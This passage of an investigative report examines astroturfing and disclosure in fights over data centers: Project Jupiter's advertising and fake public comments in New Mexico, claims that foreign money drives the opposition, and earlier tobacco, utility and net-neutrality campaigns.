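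Because Elevate settled, no court decided whether advertising about an air permit is "lobbying" under the act. Another group could refuse to disclose on the same grounds, or challenge the rule under the First Amendment, and the commission would have to start again. The announcement mentions no penalty. If Elevate paid none, it only had to disclose information, and it did so 144 days after the comment period had closed. The disclosure still came much sooner than a tax return would have, and a tax return would not have named Yucca.

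### Oracle's own campaign

In April the developer decided to replace the planned gas turbines and diesel generators with fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it (Oracle, *Public Review Opens for Updated Project Jupiter Power Plan*, 2026). The change required a new comment period, which ran from early June to July 6. The new design should emit fewer pollutants, but it is still projected to emit 10.1 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, about twice as much as Albuquerque (D'Ammassa, *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park*, 2026).

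In its *New Mexico Environment Department Letter* (2026), Oracle openly urged approval of the new application as the "proud tenant" of the campus. The project also had a website, ProjectJupiterTogether.com, and sent out canvassers in Project Jupiter T-shirts, so people could tell which side they were on, unlike with Elevate's mailers.

In September, Oracle registered under the same advertising rule and disclosed $3.44 million in spending, more than eight times what Elevate had reported. All of Oracle's reported spending went to the political consulting firm BrabenderCox, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Oracle discloses $3.44 million in spending promoting Project Jupiter* (2026). Together, the two campaigns reported spending about $3.9 million on a decision by one state agency, nearly as much as the Data Center Coalition spent in all of 2024.

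Oracle's disclosure came about five weeks after the commission announced the Elevate settlement. The lawsuit probably influenced it, although Oracle's lawyers could have concluded on their own that the rule applied. The disclosure reveals less than Elevate's list of vendors did, because it names one consultancy but not the stations, websites or canvassing firms the consultancy then paid.

### The names on the letters

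In late June, the nonprofit news site Source NM reported that residents of New Mexico's three largest cities had found their names on letters supporting Project Jupiter after canvassers for the project approached them. Soon after being approached, three residents received emails thanking them for commenting on the state's portal, according to the version of the story that News From The States published. Their names were at the bottom of identical letters that began, "I am writing to express my support for Project Jupiter."

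Elected officials then found letters in their names as well. Cristina Parajón, a state representative from Albuquerque, told Source NM that someone had used her official legislative email address, which she considered impersonation of a government official (KANW, 2026). Tammy Fiebelkorn, an Albuquerque city councilor, called the project harmful and said she was "outraged that someone would impersonate me" (KRWG, *NMDOJ to investigate allegations of fake Project Jupiter comments*, 2026). Attorney General Raúl Torrez opened an inquiry on July 9.

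Oracle had responded a day earlier with its *Project Jupiter Statement* (2026). In it, Michael Egbert, a vice president, described the outreach teams as supervised, clearly identified and trained to submit comments only for residents who chose to take part. He acknowledged allegations that "a small number of submissions" had gone through the project's website improperly, and said Oracle did not condone the use of other people's names. He also said the site had passed on every comment it received, including hundreds from opponents. He said all the disputed comments Oracle had finished reviewing were legitimate and came from "residents who happen to share the same name as someone else," but others needed further investigation.

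Shared names could explain some of the complaints, but not a letter that used Parajón's legislative email address. They are also unlikely to explain complaints from residents who met a canvasser and then got a thank-you email. Oracle did not claim that shared names explained every case. Its point about the website is more plausible, because anyone, including an opponent who wanted to embarrass the project, could have typed a politician's name into an open form.

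In August the Environment Department said people had reported problems with about 42 of more than 17,500 comments, according to News From The States. That is about one in 400, which fits Oracle's phrase "a small number," but it is a minimum because it counts only the comments that someone reported. To know about a letter with their name on it, a person would have had to find it among thousands of others or receive an unexpected email.

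### What the attorney general found in 17,419 comments

Torrez's office then examined the whole set of comments, and he sent the results to Kenney on October 14. Source NM reported them in Bowling (2026), *New Mexico AG finds 'substantial share' of Project Jupiter public comments raise concerns*. The office counted 17,419 comments and found three unusual groups. The last row of the table shows what remains after subtracting those groups.

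| Comments | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One supportive form letter, from about 9,000 internet addresses | 10,000 to 10,600 | 57–61% |
| Mostly opposed, from 17 internet addresses | About 4,700 | 27% |
| In the names of officials, local governments and organizations, from one computer | 22 | 0.1% |
| All others | About 2,100 to 2,700 | 12–15% |

The last row assumes that the groups do not overlap. Some of the 4,700 comments supported the permit and could have used the form letter, as could the 22 from one computer. But most of the 4,700 opposed the permit, so even with as much overlap as possible, no more than about 5,100 comments, or 29 percent, would fall outside all of the groups.

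Those seven in ten comments are not necessarily fake, because a form letter is a genuine comment if the person named on it chose to send it. Most of the 9,000 addresses behind the supportive letter sent only one comment, as would happen if thousands of people had each used their own phone or computer. The phone numbers look more suspicious. Most of the letters listed an out-of-state number, although the portal did not require a phone number. Many of the letters also matched a list of supporters associated with the project's website. Online ads may have drawn people from other states, or someone may have filled in the form from a contact list. Torrez has not said which he thinks is more likely.

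The opposing comments averaged about 276 per address. Advocacy groups often collect comments through their websites and forward them together, which would create that pattern even if every signer was real. A handful of people submitting comments in bulk would also create it. Records from the groups' websites could show which happened, and the project's opponents have as much reason as Oracle to produce their records.

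The 22 comments are the clearest sign of misconduct, because several of the officials named told Torrez's office that they had not written or authorized them. It is still unknown whether the person at that computer worked for the project.

"This letter does not establish who is responsible for any particular comment," Torrez wrote, adding that it does not describe anyone's intent. In his view, it does establish that officials cannot treat these comments as a measure of public opinion until someone verifies the record. He also wrote that a substantial share of them did not come from "members of the public acting on their own." That wording goes a little further than his evidence, since a resident who fills in an Oracle or Sierra Club form is still acting, though with help.

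He asked the Environment Department to preserve its records, set aside the flagged comments and mark them as unverified. He also wanted the officer in charge of the permit hearing to rule on whether those comments could count toward "significant public interest", and suggested reopening the comment period if nobody could verify them. His office also asked the developers, their consultants and their vendors to preserve records. He said the continuing review would consider whether anyone had broken criminal law. A department spokesperson said Kenney appreciated the investigation and that the department had strengthened the security of its comment system.

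The number of comments should not decide an air permit, but it did matter in getting a hearing. *New Mexico Environment Department to hold hearing for Project Jupiter data center* (Bowling, 2026) reports that the department agreed to hold one after high public interest and complaints about misused names. If someone padded the count to help the project, the effort may have backfired, because supportive letters also added to the evidence of public interest. Even the smallest estimate of the remainder, about 2,100 comments, looks like a lot of interest in one permit.

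The advertising rule could not have prevented any of this. It requires disclosure of who paid for a campaign, and in the second round most people already knew that the project was asking for their support. The only way to find out whether people agreed to send letters is to check with them. The department could check with a random sample of a few hundred commenters, which would take far less work than contacting all 17,419.

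### Hearings, court orders and a permit still pending

The department first scheduled the hearing for October 19, then moved it up to September 14. Environmental lawyers objected that this was too fast (Bowling, 2026, *Project Jupiter air quality hearing moved to September*). New Energy Economy, an advocacy group, asked the state Supreme Court to intervene, arguing that a hearing was premature because the pipeline that would supply the gas was behind schedule and still needed federal approval. The court paused the permit process on August 23. In a second order, it stopped the project from using an emergency well that critics say the state approved without public notice.

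Torrez joined that fight too. In two court filings, he accused state agencies of neglecting their duty to the public to accommodate the developers, News From The States reported. So he was not neutral about the state's handling of Project Jupiter when he wrote to Kenney in October, but his analysis of the comments is easier to trust because it was as awkward for opponents as for Oracle.

On September 17 the justices rejected both challenges and unanimously let the permit process resume, according to Salas's *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit* (2026) and KSFR's *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges* (2026). The new schedule put the public hearing on December 7, two weeks after the November 23 deadline for a decision. At the end of October, Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026)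 reported that neither the department nor the hearing officer was willing to rule on the conflict.

The developer resolved the issue in early November by waiving the air permit deadline. Willis (2026) reported in *Project Jupiter developer waives air permit deadline* that Yucca had revised its application again and joined the department in asking to postpone the December hearing. According to Gentin (2026), in *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*, this was the developers' first request for a delay. Some of the campus's buildings were already up but had no power.

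## Is opposition to data centers also organized from outside?

Many of the comments against Project Jupiter reached the state through the Sierra Club and similar organizations, which is one kind of outside help. Some supporters of data centers make a much larger claim, that foreign money and foreign governments are behind the opposition across the country. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum told an audience in May 2026 that the opposition was "not organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money", according to *The theory taking the rich by storm*, an NPR story published by Michigan Public. Opponents make a similar accusation against the industry.

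The claim that outsiders organize the opposition to data centers is strongest when its parts are taken together. European foundations have given tens of millions of dollars to national groups that want to stop or slow data centers, and national groups write guides for local opponents. A wealthy American in Shanghai funds nonprofits that attack the US AI industry, and a small socialist party with ties to those nonprofits has joined local campaigns in 14 states. Chinese and Russian state media criticize American data centers, and Chinese operators have posed online as Americans angry about their electricity bills. There is some evidence for each of these statements, but the evidence that outsiders started the opposition is very different from the evidence that they fund it or have joined it.

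### What the $39 million measures

The American Energy Institute, a nonprofit that promotes fossil fuels, produced the most quoted figure in April 2026. It searched tax filings, annual reports and grant databases and found 12 organizations that oppose data centers and had received at least $39 million from foreign donors, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Foreign Dark Money Claims Collide With Anger Over Wyoming Data Centers* (2026). The institute called the money part of "a coordinated campaign".

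The Washington Free Beacon's *Foreign Donors Fuel US Data Center Opposition, Records Show* (2026) reports that the leading donor, the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss, gave nearly $14 million to four groups that signed a letter calling for a national moratorium. Indivisible, a progressive political network, received about $7.5 million, and Americans for Financial Reform, which campaigns on financial regulation, received $4.4 million. Together they received about 85 percent of the money. The Sierra Club received $2.1 million and Greenpeace USA $50,000. These totals don't show what the money paid for. Wyss probably did not have data centers in mind for most of it, though a large general gift does free a group to take up new issues.

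Wyss's gifts, like NetChoice's general grants to Jay Goldberg's employer, do not show that the donor paid for a campaign, but readers had good reason to want to know about them.

The donors behind the $39 million are mostly Swiss, British and Danish, so the figure is not evidence about China. The term "dark money" fits these grants poorly, because it usually means spending whose source is hidden, and the institute found the grants in public records.

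A month later, the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a nonprofit that promotes bitcoin, wrote in *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) that six charities with foreign ties had put more than $2 billion into US advocacy groups, and that "a significant portion" now went to organizations driving the campaign against data centers. The $2 billion figure comes from Americans for Public Trust, a watchdog group that counts foreign gifts to US nonprofits for any cause. Its newer database has passed $5 billion, according to *Watchdog Sounds Alarm On The Left’s Massive Foreign Money Pipeline* (Kapper, 2026). The American Energy Institute's $39 million is about 2 percent of the $2 billion. The two counts may cover different donors and years, but unless the energy institute missed most of the money, "a significant portion" is a big exaggeration.

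The Bitcoin Policy Institute says its cleanest example is a $1,255,000 grant that Wyss's foundation made in 2024 to the charitable arm of Americans for Financial Reform, which signed the moratorium letter in December 2025. More than 230 organizations signed the letter, so even if all 12 of the energy institute's groups were among them, they would make up about 5 percent of the signers. The Bitcoin Policy Institute also finds it telling that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a moratorium bill 107 days after the letter. But the letter publicly asked for a national moratorium, and the purpose of such letters is to get bills introduced.

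Power the Future, an advocacy group that supports energy development, asked Representative James Comer and Senator Rand Paul, both Kentucky Republicans, to investigate what it called a "coordinated, billionaire-funded, and potentially foreign-backed political campaign". It named the Sierra Club, Food & Water Watch, Good Jobs First and the Piedmont Environmental Council, among others. Fox News reported that three organizations had received more than $13 million from environmental donors, but that it was unclear whether the donors meant the money for data center fights. Two of the three, the New Venture Fund and the Sixteen Thirty Fund, pass money on to many liberal causes.

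Power the Future also counted 188 local opposition groups in 24 states. The count shows how widely opposition has spread, but not whether any of the $13 million reached those groups. The group's own summary, *PTF Uncovers Billionaire-Funded Campaign to Sabotage America's AI and Technology Boom* in the Grant County Beat, relies on even broader totals, such as about $1 billion in grants from one funding network in 2023 and more than $150 million spent on the 2024 elections. Its most specific claim is that opponents disrupted $45.8 billion in Virginia projects. More than half of that seems to come from one project, the $24.7 billion Prince William Digital Gateway.

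### Who funds the accusers?

All three accusers are nonprofits that can leave their donors' names off their public tax returns. Power the Future is a 501(c)(4), and its founder, Daniel Turner, used to be communications director at the Charles Koch Institute, according to *Data Center Gaslighting* (Dragu, 2026). Sam Lyman, who wrote the Bitcoin Policy Institute's report, was once public policy director at Riot Platforms, a digital asset and AI infrastructure company, as his biography in the report discloses.

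Lyman's report recommends a law requiring US advocacy groups to disclose foreign funding, and it urges local officials to find out who funds the organizations that address them. That is sensible advice, but the report does not name the institute's donors, so a county board following it would have to ask both the institute and the Sierra Club who funds them.

Like PwC's job totals, the accusations have been repeated without their original qualifications. *Stop foreign interests from stealing America’s AI future* (2026), a Washington Examiner op-ed by Bartlett Cleland of the Institute for Policy Innovation, cited the $39 million in describing local protests as "part of a manufactured opposition campaign bankrolled from abroad". The institute's president wrote the Star-Telegram column defending data centers. Turner was more careful. He told Fox News that communities certainly had a lot to discuss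 about data centers, and asked whether "radical green groups" were paying for the opposition.

### The American in Shanghai

The Bitcoin Policy Institute's most serious evidence concerns Neville Roy Singham, an American who lives in Shanghai and sold his software company in 2017 for a reported $785 million. Organizations he controls sent about $278 million to six US nonprofits from 2017 through 2023. In 2023 the New York Times found that groups in his network coordinated with each other and closely followed Chinese government positions. The network includes the think tank Tricontinental and the antiwar group CodePink, and it provided roughly a quarter of CodePink's budget.

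This is good evidence of an undisclosed political network with views close to Beijing's, but much weaker evidence about data centers. The institute writes that the network spent nearly five years opposing US AI infrastructure, AI labs and export controls, but the older articles it cites are about limits on selling chips to China. The earliest example it gives of the network attacking US data centers is a CodePink article from January 2026, by which time several cities had already rejected projects.

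The institute also overstates the link to the Chinese government. It says an Indian case "judicially identified" the government as the source of Singham's payments there, but it cites a police chargesheet, which states the police's accusations. Senator Tom Cotton (2026) then wrote to the Justice Department that "various investigations have found" that the Chinese government funds the network. The money could also have come from Singham's sale of his company.

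A second part of the investigation looked for the network on the ground. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's findings page, *Foreign Influence in the Campaign Against American AI*, lists 21 local campaigns in 14 states that involved the Party for Socialism and Liberation (PSL), a US party that won 167,772 votes for president in 2024. The institute credits the party as a "critical mobilizer" in campaigns that delayed, shrank or blocked $23.6 billion in projects. The sum comes from five of them:

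$5 billion + $3.6 billion + $2 billion + $1 billion + $12 billion = $23.6 billion

The $12 billion project in DeForest, Wisconsin, makes up half of the total. The $3.6 billion is for a campus near Tucson, which the developer moved to land outside the city after the council refused to annex the site. The refusal delayed the project, which was a real win for opponents, but the $3.6 billion investment was not lost.

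The party's role also varies a lot. In Monterey Park, California, its Los Angeles chapter was one of six partners in a group that gathered about 4,500 signatures for a ban on data centers, and about 86 percent of voters then approved it. Organizers can get a measure onto the ballot, but a party that small cannot supply 86 percent of the vote. In Prince George's County, Maryland, the party's own petition collected more than 20,000 signatures before the county paused permits, so it probably played a larger part there.

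None of the institute's 34 headline figures is a payment to any of the 21 campaigns. *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (Masley 2026) describes the connection as an overlap in leadership between the party and groups Singham funds. Masley usually defends data centers, but he found the evidence for Chinese influence weak. He accepts that these activists, along with many angry residents, helped block projects in one or two places.

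### One report, several letters

Members of Congress started asking for federal inquiries within weeks of the bitcoin report. On June 4, 2026, Republicans Brett Guthrie, John Joyce and Bob Latta, of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, asked the FBI and the heads of President Trump's science advisory council for a briefing on foreign campaigns. Dragu reports that the three congressmen cited the Bitcoin Policy Institute and Power the Future. One of the council's heads, David Sacks, was a regular host of the podcast *All-In*, where a fund manager had already suggested that the Chinese Communist Party was funding a campaign.

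Cotton wrote to the Justice Department six days later. His letter's two footnotes cite the bitcoin report and the 2023 New York Times investigation of Singham, which predates the current fight over data centers. He repeated the claim that "a significant portion" of the $2 billion went to the groups leading the campaign. In July, Representative Lance Gooden (2026) also asked the department to investigate, citing the bitcoin report and OpenAI's findings about Chinese accounts.

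These letters mostly rely on one think tank's work, so they should not count as separate evidence, even though they look like growing concern from several offices. The bitcoin report leaves the central question of whether the different efforts "formally coordinate" to federal agencies.

Jason Smith, the Missouri Republican who chairs the House Ways and Means Committee, has gone furthest. He told the news site NOTUS that China funds numerous nonprofits that are turning Americans against data centers, and he asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to end their tax exemptions. (Lyman had been Bessent's chief speechwriter.) In September, Smith and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, urged the Internal Revenue Service to investigate, as Nomani and Mizell (2026) reported in *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*. Smith and Moolenaar had asked the agency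 in April to examine Singham's groups. When the bitcoin report came out in May, prosecutors had not charged any of those groups under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work for a foreign government to register, and none had lost its tax exemption.

Some conservatives criticize this theory too. Dragu, a writer for the right-wing magazine *The New American*, which also distrusts the green donors, argued that higher bills, noise and water shortages would have angered people "even if there were no Soros or China to speak of".

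### Foreign accounts join an American argument

There is solid evidence that Chinese operators have posted about data centers. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments. The operators wrote prompts in Chinese asking for comments and comic strips in English. Posing as Americans, they posted the results on X with links to real news stories about the price of power. In several posts, they blamed data centers for rising prices in auctions where a regional grid operator pays power plants to be available.

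OpenAI found no evidence that the posts had spread much beyond the accounts that published them. Ben Nimmo, who leads its threat investigations, told reporters, "This was not a case of an influence operation creating a debate." OpenAI needs new data centers and would benefit if the public blamed China for the opposition to them, so its statement that the campaign failed is more believable than a statement that it succeeded would have been.

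In late August, X said it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, and that 200 of them, or one in a thousand, had posted about AI and energy. Axios reported this in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), a headline much stronger than the evidence, though the article called domestic opposition "very real". X's owner, Elon Musk, also has an AI business that depends on data centers.

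Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, then searched an archive of suspended accounts for a hashtag visible in X's screenshots. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that he found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts whose posts nobody had liked or shared. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," he said. His search would have missed accounts that did not use the hashtag. X's announcement about the fake posts had 3.2 million views, so it reached far more people than the posts did.

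The hashtag also appears in OpenAI's report, which suggests that both companies found the same operation. Renée DiResta says in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that it looks like part of the same network. She used to study such campaigns at Stanford and cautions that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact." In 2022 her team examined six Chinese and Iranian networks that had posted about the US midterms, and 84 percent of their 705,864 tweets got no likes. She points out that X has not said how many people saw the 200 accounts or what the other 199,800 accounts were doing.

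State media are a separate matter because they publish under their own names. Alethea's *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026) counted about 700 mentions of data centers in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state outlets from January through June 2026, or about four a day. Alethea sells monitoring of such threats to companies, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but it also says that foreign governments "did not create this grievance". Its clearest examples of secret Russian fabrication, including a fake TechCrunch page, were about a data center in Armenia. The New York Times covered Alethea's findings in July, in an article quoted in Slashdot's *China, Russia and Others Seek To Inflame Debate Over AI Data Centers*, and said the effect on public opinion "remains to be seen".

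Much of the state media coverage is also hard to distinguish from ordinary news. Wired's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* notes that the Chinese stories in the bitcoin report were about rising energy costs and local protests, which American outlets had covered many times.

The foreign pages with the largest known audiences may have no political purpose. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) describes "Indiana Life", a Facebook account with 44,000 followers that is run by someone in Bangladesh and repeatedly warns Indiana about data centers. Graphika, a social media analysis company, told Wired that pages like this may exist only to make money. It found that Americans were leading the online argument. Indiana residents can also hear from Indiana Connects, which a trade group in Virginia organizes.

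In the same Axios article, pro-AI groups blamed China and its proxies for waves of posts but admitted they could not say how many came from there. Their examples came from accounts in South Asia, Africa and Poland, and at least two repeated real American news. The accusers included Steve DelBianco of NetChoice and Taylor Budowich, the founder of Innovation Council Action.

Accusations against particular organizations have held up less well. Kevin O'Leary, a television investor who planned a very large data center in Utah, said his staff had found two "cells" there working for China. One was Alliance for a Better Utah, a nonprofit that has helped residents sue over the project. NPR checked its tax records and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the past decade and too little to include the millions from China that O'Leary alleged. The other, a consultancy for Democratic candidates,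 said nobody pays it to post. O'Leary did not answer NPR's questions.

The order of events is the best evidence that foreign accounts joined the opposition instead of creating it. Citizens Action Coalition of Indiana, a consumer group, called for a statewide moratorium in 2024. Tucson's council rejected a data center project 7–0 in August 2025, and Google withdrew one in Indianapolis that September, minutes before a vote it was about to lose. The earliest Chinese state video about data centers cited in the bitcoin report dates from October 2025, and the posts Linvill found came three months later. Linvill says he can't rule out that China quietly pays influencers, but he told NPR, "We haven't found much." ScheerPost's *Will reports of foreign influence campaigns be used to discredit valid criticisms* (2026) notes that Lyman has also acknowledged "an organic opposition."

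### What national groups give local opponents

National and regional groups do help local opponents of data centers, mostly with expertise, organizing and publicity, and usually under their own names.

Food & Water Watch organized the December 2025 moratorium letter and has organizers in states such as Pennsylvania. The AI Now Institute and MediaJustice published guides for local campaigns within weeks of each other that winter. The Bitcoin Policy Institute calls these "two coordinated playbooks", but the similar timing is weak evidence of coordination, and both guides are public. A resident who copies an argument from one of them still chooses to make it, much as a legislator chooses to introduce ALEC's model bill, but in both cases the audience should know where the text came from.

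The Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group in northern Virginia, convenes the Virginia Data Center Reform Coalition. Its land use director, Julie Bolthouse, told Hendrix that the coalition began because "at the local level, we were losing every battle." The coalition now sends members to lobby in Richmond and advises communities elsewhere in Virginia facing their first proposal. A county in southern Virginia that gets its arguments from people near Washington is literally getting outside help, but those people live beside the world's largest concentration of data centers and have experience with them that a county new to the issue lacks.

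Citizens Action Coalition of Indiana took part in the case on how a utility, Indiana Michigan Power, would connect data centers, which few residents could do alone. Its program director, Ben Inskeep, said the companies brought several expert witnesses. He now spends more time on data centers than on anything else. The group signed the settlement along with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, the Data Center Coalition and the state's consumer advocate. Because it negotiated with the industry and settled, the group seems unlikely to be part of a foreign plot to stop data centers.

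These groups are less open about their money than about their aims. Like the industry's nonprofits, they don't have to name their donors. Foundations reveal some of the funding by publishing their grants, which is how the bitcoin report traced Oak Foundation money to 350.org and three other signers of the moratorium letter. The report traced foreign money to signers, but not to Food & Water Watch, which organized the letter.

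Money is hardest to trace when it goes through fiscal sponsorship, in which a charity lends its legal status to a project that has not set up its own. Donors give to the sponsor, and the project files no separate tax return. The bitcoin report points to the Climate and Clean Energy Equity Fund, a project of the New Venture Fund that supports state and local groups. It says national guides are meant for "exactly the kind" of groups this fund supports, but it does not name a local opponent of data centers that received a grant. If one did, local residents would probably have no easy way to find out.

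### The same tests for both sides

Three questions that apply to the industry's groups also apply here: who is the sponsor, do the members exist, and who writes the message?

| Campaign | Sponsor named to the audience? | Real, identifiable members? | Who writes the message? |
|---|---|---|---|
| America Connects ads | No; the local brand appears instead | The websites examined list none | The same ad runs in several states with small changes |
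| National moratorium letter | Yes, Food & Water Watch | Yes, more than 230 organizations | National advocates |
| Virginia Data Center Reform Coalition | Yes, the Piedmont Environmental Council | Yes, it publishes a list | The council and member groups |
| PSL campaigns | Usually, through named party chapters | Yes, though often few beside the other residents | Party organizers and their local partners |
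| "Indiana Life" on Facebook | No | Followers, but no known local members | Someone in Bangladesh |

The established groups do much better than America Connects on the first two questions. The difference is smaller on the third because national staff write many of the letters and guides that local people use. A commissioner who gets 200 copies of one letter learns little about what the senders think. The comments on Project Jupiter raised the same problem.

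Some opponents could still be front groups. According to Dragu, the Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, has reported that Democratic operatives with ties to groups funded by George Soros are steering a large Facebook group against data centers. A Facebook group can hide its organizers more easily than a nonprofit because it does not have to register with a state or file a tax return. If its administrators work for a political organization, they should tell the group's members.

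## How does this compare with earlier tobacco, energy and tech campaigns?

Outsiders can rarely prove who runs an anonymous Facebook group or who pays for a locally branded ad during a fight. Six older campaigns are easier to judge because a lawsuit, an official inquiry, sworn testimony or a local reporter later revealed who paid and through whom.

| Campaign | Payer | Vehicle | Known spending | How it came to light | Did the payer get its way? | Penalty |
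|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about secondhand smoke, from 1993 | Philip Morris | The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition | $37,500 a month to the PR firm APCO | Internal documents that legal settlements made public | Mostly not; many states and cities later banned indoor smoking | Settlements closed three other tobacco-funded bodies |
| Limits on lawsuits, 1990s | Philip Morris and other tobacco companies | Citizens Against Lawsuit Abuse groups | Nearly $1 million to APCO in 1995 | An APCO lobbyist's speech; internal documents | Yes, in at least one state, by the lobbyist's account | None known |
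| New Orleans gas plant, 2017–18 | Entergy New Orleans | Paid crowds at council hearings | $29,000 for one hearing; over $1 million for the whole campaign | A local news site, then a council inquiry | Yes | $5 million |
| Ohio House Bill 6, 2017–20 | FirstEnergy | Two 501(c)(4)s | About $60 million | Federal criminal investigation | Yes, until legislators repealed the nuclear subsidies in 2021 | $230 million federal and $20 million state; prison for the House speaker |
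| Solar farm in Knox County, Ohio, 2023–24 | A retired gas-equipment executive, among others | Knox Smart Development | Not public | Reporters and sworn testimony | State had not ruled when the reporting appeared | None known |
| Net neutrality repeal, 2017 | Broadband for America | Marketing firms that faked comments | $4.2 million | New York attorney general's inquiry | Yes | About $5 million, all from the marketing firms |

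The payer got its way in four of the six cases. That doesn't show that the campaigns caused those outcomes, and people probably investigate winners more often than losers. The public usually learned about the payer too late to use the information. The New Orleans story broke about two months after the council approved the plant, the Ohio arrests came a year after House Bill 6 passed, and New York's report appeared more than three years after the net neutrality vote. New Mexico was quick by comparison, exposing Elevate New Mexico's donor while the permit was still pending.

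### Local names for a tobacco client

The closest precedent for America Connects is Citizens Against Lawsuit Abuse. In the 1990s, tobacco companies wanted laws that would limit lawsuits over their products, but few people would have asked legislators to help them. *APCO Associates*, a page in the University of Bath's Tobacco Tactics database, describes how APCO built a network of seemingly local groups to argue for those laws. The groups told reporters and legislators that they were funded by small donations from ordinary citizens, but Philip Morris's proposed 1995 budget set aside $130,000 for the Louisiana group alone.

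The law firm Arnold & Porter, which represented Philip Morris, founded APCO in 1984. APCO grew by serving Philip Morris before it took on other tobacco companies and then other industries. At a conference in February 1994, APCO vice president Neal Cohen said that to help an industry that people "disliked intensely" pass a bill, he had brought in people who were themselves afraid of lawsuits. A New York Times reporter wrote that the theme of the speech was "the importance of keeping the public in the dark" about the clients. Cohen replied that he had not advised anyone to hide a client, and that his job was to find allies who honestly supported the bill.

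That defense has some merit. A shop owner who fears a lawsuit can sincerely want the law changed, whoever pays for the mailing. But the groups also lied about their funding, and their members' sincerity doesn't excuse that.

The Data Center Coalition has been more open than that. Josh Levi confirms its link to America Connects when reporters ask, and the reporting on those groups doesn't show that they invented small donors. The Consumer Energy Alliance is more like the lawsuit groups because it claims in its slogan to speak for consumers.

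APCO's other tobacco project was The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, or TASSC. In December 1992, the US Environmental Protection Agency concluded that secondhand smoke caused cancer and killed about 3,000 American nonsmokers a year. APCO warned Philip Morris that industry spokespeople were "not always credible or appropriate messengers", and then organized TASSC to look like an independent body of scientists and policymakers that objected to "junk science" in general.

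APCO Associates' *Revised Plan for the Public Launching of TASSC (Through 1993)* (1993) included the goal of preparing for a grassroots effort "to assist Philip Morris with its issues nationally and in target states". The plan recommended starting outside Washington and New York, partly to avoid "cynical reporters" and partly because TASSC's likely opponents concentrated on the biggest markets. One criterion for choosing cities was whether they were in states where Philip Morris planned to be active in 1994. The launch would cost from about $59,000 with a three-city media tour to about $91,000 with an eight-city tour. The tour's main spokesman was Garrey Carruthers, a former governor of New Mexico.

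The plan also called for member kits with suggested text for opinion pieces, and for "boilerplate" speeches and op-eds that field representatives could use. Reporters have not found such direct evidence of a campaign to place op-eds for data centers. Heath Haussamen suspects that data center companies seek out places with little local news. The plan's comments on smaller markets show that APCO did think that way about reporters in 1993, but the data center industry has an obvious reason to advertise in Indiana or North Carolina, where it wants to build.

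Philip Morris also tried to change what counts as proof of a health hazard. UCSF's *Internal documents reveal tobacco industry strategy to undermine unwelcome research* (2001) summarizes a study by Elisa Ong and Stanton Glantz, who found in the company's files that it promoted standards called "Good Epidemiology Practices" at seemingly independent seminars in the United States, Europe and China from 1994 to 2000. Under these standards, a study could not have established a hazard if the risk it measured fell below a threshold, which was higher than the risk scientists had found for secondhand smoke. The Data Center Coalition's use of PwC studies is much milder, since nobody is trying to stop Virginia's auditors from using a different definition of a data center job.

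In 2009, APCO worked for Philip Morris International again, opposing a ban on displaying cigarettes in shops. It now advertises data center advisory services. Its part in the Elevate New Mexico ads led Glenn Wikle, an environmental activist in Santa Fe, to tell Jackson and Totoni that the firm has "an extraordinary rap sheet when it comes to astroturfing." That record justifies asking APCO what it did for Elevate. But TASSC dates from more than thirty years ago, and probably few of the people who planned it still work at the firm, so it is poor evidence of what APCO did in 2026.

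### Hired crowds and invented comments

Entergy New Orleans, the city's electric utility, wanted the city council to approve a gas plant in eastern New Orleans costing about $210 million. It first tried to find real supporters. Contractors wrote remarks for types of speaker, including a resident displaced by Hurricane Katrina, and sometimes then looked for someone who fit. One script was in the voice of a single mother of three who was not worried about her bill. Entergy also planned to ask for help from nonprofits it had given money to. One of Entergy's managers later told investigators that "most people didn't want to come."

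In 2017 Entergy hired the Hawthorn Group, a public affairs firm, which in turn hired a company called Crowds on Demand. Its recruits, some of them professional actors, received $60 to $200 each to attend hearings in October 2017 and February 2018. Hawthorn's president said that finding genuine supporters would have been "time consuming". The council approved the plant 6 to 1 in March 2018. The Lens, a nonprofit news site in the city, then reported the payments, and the council hired a former federal prosecutor and a retired judge to investigate.

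According to The Lens' *Entergy investigators*, the investigation found that two weeks before the October hearing, Entergy's chief executive, Charles Rice, asked how many people Hawthorn could supply. "If Hawthorn can get more people I will pay," he wrote, and he agreed to pay $29,000 for 75 attendees and 10 speakers.

The New Orleans City Council called its proposed $5 million fine against Entergy the largest it had ever imposed (*Council Announces $5M Fine and Penalty Procedure for Entergy*, 2018). In February 2019 the council confirmed the fine and dropped its proposals to rescind the plant's approval (The Lens, *Entergy fined $5 million, can move forward with new power plant*, 2019). The Lens had calculated that Entergy would earn some $23 million from its guaranteed return of about 11 percent on the plant, more than four times the fine. One council member's nonprofit had received at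 least $27,625 from Entergy, partly for work on the campaign for the plant.

The most similar allegation about a data center comes from Doña Ana County, where Project Jupiter is under construction. Daisy Maldonado, a candidate for the county commission, told Jackson and Totoni that a man who introduced himself as a community organizer had recruited people to speak well of the project. She later learned that he worked for BorderPlex Digital Assets, one of the companies behind it. Others said he had spoken at county meetings without naming his employer. BorderPlex did not respond to a request for comment. If the accounts are right, he misled people about who he was, but nobody has said that he paid the speakers.

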